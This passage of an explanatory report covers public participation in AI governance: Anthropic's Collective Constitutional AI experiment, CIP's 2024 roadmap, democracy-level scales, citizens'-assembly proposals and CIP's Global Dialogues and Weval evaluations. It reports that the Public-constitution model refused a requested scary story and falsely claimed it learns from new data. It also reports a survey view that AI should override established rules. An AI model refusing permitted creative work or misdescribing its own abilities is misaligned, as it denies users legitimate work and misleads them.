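The Elo scores come from paid raters, who chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply. Claude Instant 1.2 was set at zero. A gap of 22 points means raters would prefer the Standard model in about 53 of 100 comparisons. The paper, *Collective Constitutional AI*, describes this gap as only just statistically significant, while Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant difference. A table in the paper labels the row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but the paper's text treats a higher score as better. Either way, the gap is small, and the public's principles did not noticeably damage the model's abilities.

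The two models differed most clearly in bias. The researchers tested for it with BBQ, using questions that give too little information for a definite answer to see whether a model falls back on stereotypes. The Public model was less biased than the Standard model on all nine social dimensions tested, and the difference was especially large for disability and physical appearance. The researchers suggested that the public's emphasis on accessibility might explain the result for disability. That is plausible, but they compared two whole constitutions and cannot say which principles reduced the bias. They also describe only one model trained on each constitution, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary if Anthropic repeated the training.

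On OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with those of Americans in opinion polls, the Public model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative than the Standard model across the whole political spectrum. The researchers attributed this to the Public model declining more often to give an opinion. Participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, and a chatbot that withholds political opinions will not answer polls as they do. Declining to give an opinion may also have helped the Public model on BBQ, where the right response is often that the question cannot be answered.

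None of these tests measured whether the Public model followed its constitution. The researchers instead offered examples, from prompts that two of them had written to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained why it was real, while the Standard model declined to take a view. The Standard model wrote a very scary story about death when asked for one, but the Public model refused, in keeping with a principle that favours the "least scary" response. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on how to write and evaluate constitutions, pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how far models trained on a constitution obey particular principles.

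Another example shows how a well-meant principle can go wrong. One principle in the public's constitution favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the Public model whether it could learn new things, it answered "Absolutely!" and said that more data made it smarter. The Standard model correctly said that it did not learn from new experiences. The Public model's answer fitted the principle about learning but conflicted with the public's many principles about truthfulness. It also encouraged the same misunderstanding that a participant in the OpenAI roundtable had at the start.

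The tests may also have understated the effect of the public's principles. Anthropic trained both models on the same prompts, and some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. A principle about creativity, for example, has little effect if few prompts call for creativity. Anthropic later called using the same prompts "likely a mistake". The researchers thought that future participants should see examples of a model's behaviour before voting and be able to discuss the principles with one another.

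Other organisations would have found the experiment hard to repeat. The researchers doubted that they could have trained the models without close help from the people who had developed Constitutional AI.

### What reached the released Claude

*The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the technical document Anthropic published with the models in March 2024, states that the company added a principle to Claude's constitution in response to the project. The principle tells Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the constitution's principles were the same as those Anthropic had published in May 2023, according to the document. CIP's 2024 roadmap makes a much larger claim, that Anthropic based Claude 3 on the public's constitution.

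One principle out of 75 is a modest result, but that principle, on disability, did reach a commercial product. Anthropic chose which principle to adopt, and picked one that filled a gap in its own list and that few people would oppose. Anthropic also credited the principle with "lower model stereotype bias", but the 2023 experiment cannot establish that because it never tested the principle on its own.

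### Anthropic's 2026 constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors, alongside Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky, several Claude models and "many other contributors". In the accompanying announcement, *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, and expected to keep consulting experts in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology. The announcement describes no survey or assembly of the public, and there is no sign that Anthropic repeated the 2023 process.

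The new document is also mostly explanation, because Anthropic had come to believe that a model needs to understand the reasons for its principles, not just be given a list. Polis produces short statements without reasons, which suited the old constitution much better than the new one. Anthropic could still have asked a citizens' assembly to comment on a draft, as it asked the experts.

Since 2023, Anthropic has consulted people on a larger scale, but about what they want from AI rather than which principles a model should follow. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes a survey of 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, many of whom said they wanted more time for life outside work. The survey reached far beyond the United States, but it covered only people who already used Claude, and wishes like these do not determine how Claude should behave.

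Some critics of the new constitution propose other sources of public authority. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, recommend that Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration that the earlier constitution drew on. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that some decisions, such as whether armed forces should use AI to identify bombing targets, do not belong in a company's constitution at all. A public vote on how Claude should answer its users would not have decided that question either, and the article would leave it to legislatures, treaties and democratic publics.

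## The 2024 roadmap to democratic AI and what followed

In March 2024 the Collective Intelligence Project published *A Roadmap to Democratic AI*, a much broader plan than the 2023 programme. The roadmap defines democracy as a set of adaptable, accountable institutions that gather information from many people and act on it, provide public goods, and protect people's freedom, wellbeing and autonomy. "Democratic AI" means an AI industry that does the same by default. Elections and consultations can help, but a company that regularly consults the public could still fall short of this definition.

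CIP named three conditions for democratic AI by 2030:

- Society's ability to make decisions together begins to keep pace with AI, partly because people use AI to translate and run their discussions.
- Public input continually shapes the most important AI systems, and people can opt out of them.
- The organisations that build powerful AI face checks and balances, and nobody monopolises the data and computing power they need.

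The third condition goes furthest beyond the 2023 assemblies. CIP wanted institutions able "to actually compel action based on the public interest", whereas the assemblies could not compel OpenAI or Anthropic to act. CIP now called public input "necessary but not sufficient". The white paper had already proposed new institutions, so CIP was returning to a part of its original plan that the assemblies had left out.

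CIP did not cover labour movements, the welfare state or AI's effects on national democracy, saying it was at heart a research and development lab. That is a large omission for a plan about compelling companies to act, since unions and legislatures already have some power to compel them.

### The six directions

The roadmap sets out six directions for work in 2024, each with several proposals:

- Collective fine-tuning means adjusting an existing model to suit a group's values, as Anthropic did with the public's constitution. CIP was working on an open-source version of Constitutional AI that groups could run without the method's original developers.
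- CIP wanted public input at more points in a model's life, including the tests that decide whether a company releases it. After a serious incident, an "evaluation jury" would decide on a proportionate response.
- On open source, CIP argued that access to a model does not give people a say in it, because programmers still choose its guardrails. It suggested adding a way to collect public input to the Constitutional AI software of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.
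- CIP hoped to see alignment assemblies in five more regions in 2024 and offered advice and, if necessary, funding. It was especially interested in countries where many people label data for AI systems.
- AI tools could help more people discuss complicated decisions, which usually get less detailed participation because discussion takes so much time. One proposal was instant translation between participants. CIP urged great caution about letting AI agents deliberate on people's behalf.
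- AI companies would set up permanent stakeholder councils, with members chosen through some mix of broad sampling, self-selection and expertise. CIP's models were Meta's Oversight Board and a permanent citizens' council in Belgium.

These proposals would shift very different amounts of power. Public tests could stop a release if the company were bound by the results. CIP described who might sit on a stakeholder council but not which decisions the council could overrule, so a company could create one and give up very little power. CIP also conceded that firmer commitments by companies to limit their profits might improve people's lives more than democratic input would.

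### How much power a consultation gives the public

The main criticism of the assemblies is that the company remains in control. It helps choose the question, and it decides when to ask it and what to do with the answer. In *Toward Democracy Levels for AI*, Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) offered a way to measure how far a company or regulator has given up that control. They ask whether a democratic process informs a decision, specifies the options, makes the decision, starts new processes, or governs the rules for all of this. They also require some kind of equality among participants at an essential stage, which CIP's definition of democracy does not mention.

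Their example is a set of rules on how an AI may persuade people:

| Level | What the democratic process can do | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes them alone |
| 1 | Inform the company, which chooses when to consult and about what | Participants make recommendations, which the company interprets |
| 2 | Make a decision that takes effect by default | The company adopts the participants' rules unless it amends or vetoes them under criteria or a procedure set in advance |
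| 3 | Make a binding decision | The company must adopt the rules if they are feasible |
| 4 | Make binding decisions whenever an agreed condition is met | Participants update the rules every year, or before each new model |
| 5 | Help to control when and how such processes take place | A system of democratic checks and balances decides when to reopen the rules |

A committed audience belongs at Level 1. OpenAI had promised to reply to the 2023 report but kept control of every decision. Level 2 would have required it to agree beforehand that the recommendations would take effect unless it overruled them in a specified way.

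Ovadya and colleagues describe Anthropic's assembly as "arguably" a move from Level 0 to Level 1, with a few features closer to Level 2. Level 1 is about right for the Claude that people actually use, because Anthropic decided which principle to adopt. The experimental model that Anthropic trained on the public's principles could reasonably be placed at Level 2 on its own, since those principles took effect once the researchers had selected, merged and reworded them.

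Ovadya and colleagues give no rule for when a higher level is worth its drawbacks, but they warn of a backlash if a process has more power than the quality of its deliberation justifies. That warning supports CIP's decision to start small, given the doubts about online votes without discussion. A process can also rate high on power and low on representation. They rate the Oversight Board's rulings on content at Level 4 for the power Meta has handed over, within a very small remit, but below Level 1 for representation. A stakeholder council with many self-selected members could have the same weakness.

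### Landemore's case for an independent assembly

Some advocates of public participation want someone other than the AI companies to run the process. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by the political theorist Hélène Landemore with Audrey Tang, argues for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the leading AI companies and national governments.

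Their argument starts from the race between AI developers. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI models to improve more slowly, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang think the race would continue anyway, because the United States and China each fear that the other would take advantage of a pause. They compare this to a "stag hunt", a problem from game theory. If every hunter stays at their post, they catch a stag and all eat well, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay leaves to chase a hare. Each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, unlike in the better-known prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by cheating whatever the others do. The players therefore most need assurance that the others will cooperate.

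They argue that this assurance requires a way to verify that everyone is keeping to the agreed pace, and a witness all sides trust. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access. But those evaluators work by arrangement with the companies and judge them against the companies' own risk thresholds, which will not reassure a rival government.

This is a good reason for independence, since an assembly commissioned by an American company would carry little weight in Beijing. But the argument assumes that both governments would rather slow down together than win. If either would rather win, a trusted witness will not change its mind. The assembly would also depend on technical experts to find out what the companies were doing.

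A month earlier, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had proposed a plan that starts with the companies, because only their chatbots can reach hundreds of millions of people quickly. It has three stages:

- AI models would consult people around the world and draft a short statement, within months, of what people want AI to do and never do.
- Participants would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators.
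- Local and national citizens' assemblies would follow, combined with referendums where possible, and a final global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. The United Nations would be the natural convener.

Landemore recognised that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that the models could distort what people tell them. She cited an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or individualist than any society surveyed. The finished document would have no more legal force than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so companies could still disregard it, with some damage to their reputations.

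CIP works with the companies because they can change their models now. In All Tech Is Human's *Divya Siddarth profile interview*, Siddarth called for "leverage points in AI development for public input" and for repeated proof that collective intelligence works better than closed development. An independent assembly would be freer to choose its questions, but it would still need somebody to carry out its decisions. But Landemore, who advised OpenAI's 2023 grants programme, complained that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had built on its early experiments. The 2023 assemblies had little effect on either company's products, which supports that complaint. The two approaches are compatible, though, and Tang has worked on both, as a senior research fellow at CIP since May 2024.

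### What came of the plans for 2024

There is no good evidence that alignment assemblies reached five more regions in 2024. The Collective Intelligence Project does not mention this target in its 2024 annual report. The only assembly it describes in detail is Taiwan's on information integrity, and Taiwan had already held one in 2023. It also lists early talks with Bhutan's government and a World Bank meeting in Montenegro about AI governance in smaller countries, but neither was an assembly.

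CIP did expand geographically in another way, by starting to build "Community Models" with partners in Brazil, India and Africa. Groups can adjust these models using their own principles and knowledge. One partner was collecting the wisdom of elders around the world, and another wanted a chatbot for people leaving prison. These projects followed the roadmap's first direction and gave communities more control over a model than a survey would. But they had no committed audience, so they were not alignment assemblies.

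Two smaller plans in the roadmap also had mixed results at best. CIP expected 500 to 1,000 people to join an expanded Creative Commons process in February 2024. This was probably the survey with Open Future, in which 265 people voted. CIP also planned at least one public consultation for the UK's AI Safety Institute in early 2024. In its annual report, CIP says it helped found two of the institute's teams, on AI's effects on society and on democracy, but doesn't mention a consultation.

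The least progress was on new institutions. CIP co-wrote a paper on how AI companies could democratise their governance, and in 2025 it helped create a forum that sets standards for independent evaluators. But its reviews of 2024 and 2025 record no stakeholder council at any AI company, although such councils were the roadmap's most direct proposal for giving the public a permanent place inside a company.

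### Global Dialogues

CIP instead put much of its effort into Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations about AI. In the 2024 pilot, 1,200 participants in 68 countries answered 40 questions in eight languages. CIP ran it with Remesh, which makes software for large group discussions, and Prolific, which recruits people for online research. According to *Democracy and AI*, CIP's review of 2025, six more dialogues that year involved more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries.

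Global Dialogues uses a different method from the 2023 assemblies. The OpenAI and Anthropic assemblies asked Americans about one decision that a partner had agreed to consider, and participants wrote many of the statements themselves. In Global Dialogues, CIP asks people in many countries a long list of questions, often using imagined scenarios to make the trade-offs clearer, and then offers the results to any company or government that might use them. CIP can therefore ask about subjects that no company would choose, but usually no one has committed to considering the results.

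The results can be uncomfortable for an organisation that promotes democracy. In 2025, 58 per cent of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives, and 28 per cent thought an AI should override established rules if it calculated a better outcome. But in the pilot, more than 75 per cent were willing to give up significant benefits, including medical advances, to stop any single actor from dominating AI. People may like the idea of competent AI but still fear whoever controls it.

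CIP calls Global Dialogues the world's "most representative signal" of what people want from AI. The geographical range is impressive, but the pilot averaged only about 18 participants per country. Large regions can be compared cautiously with a sample of that size, but it is far too small to describe opinion in most countries.

### From public opinion to tests of AI models

CIP's other main project is Weval, a platform where experts and community groups without technical training can write tests for AI models. It lets CIP and its partners turn public concerns into evaluations without waiting for a company such as OpenAI to do it.

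For one test, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives discussed what would make an AI politically biased. The process produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers, and CIP reported over 70 per cent consensus across the political groups on what counts as bias. In Sri Lanka, CIP and local organisations tested models on practical questions before the 2025 local elections. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when testers supplied local context.

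The largest evaluation is Samiksha, which CIP launched in India in 2025 with Microsoft Research and Karya, an organisation that pays workers across the country to create and check data. It covers health, farming, education and law, with more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages and over 100,000 human evaluations. Participants judge whether an answer would be safe and useful where they live, not just whether they prefer it.

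It is much less clear whether developers have changed their models as a result. CIP reported that Meta and Cohere, another AI developer, used findings from Global Dialogues to test their assumptions and shape their evaluation plans. It also wrote that Weval's tests had influenced "model tuning, safety decisions, and release planning". But CIP did not identify a model, a release or a specific change, so these claims are hard to check. Anthropic is a named partner in the Indian evaluations of law and agriculture, which shows that it is interested in the work. The disability principle in Claude's earlier constitution is still the best-documented change a developer has made to a product because of CIP.

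### CIP and its founders in late 2026

The Collective Intelligence Project has continued to run surveys and evaluations. In August 2026 it published a survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI's role in democracy, and in October it published an evaluation of free expression that drew on 2,200 people in the United States, Britain and India.

CIP wants several governments and AI companies to be using Global Dialogues and Weval routinely by 2027 when they release, buy or oversee AI models. Government purchasing may be the most promising of these uses. A company can ignore a survey, but it has a strong reason to fix its model if a ministry will otherwise buy from a competitor. The public would still be informing a decision, which is Level 1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, but the government could then compel the company to act.

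Siddarth is CIP's executive director. Huang is a research scientist on Anthropic's Societal Impacts team and an adviser to CIP, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Saffron Huang*. CIP itself gives her a more formal role, as a director and secretary of its board. The board's interim president works on language models at Google, whose charitable arm funds CIP.

CIP is therefore testing AI models while employees of two major developers help to govern it. This ties CIP to the industry through its board as well as its funding, but it does not show that any result is biased, and Huang joined Anthropic about a year after the 2023 assembly. CIP's judgements of Claude and Gemini, and its claims about its own influence on developers, need confirmation from people with no ties to CIP or the developers. CIP has made such checks easier for Global Dialogues by sharing the data with outside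 researchers. Its board could also require directors to step aside from decisions about their own employer.
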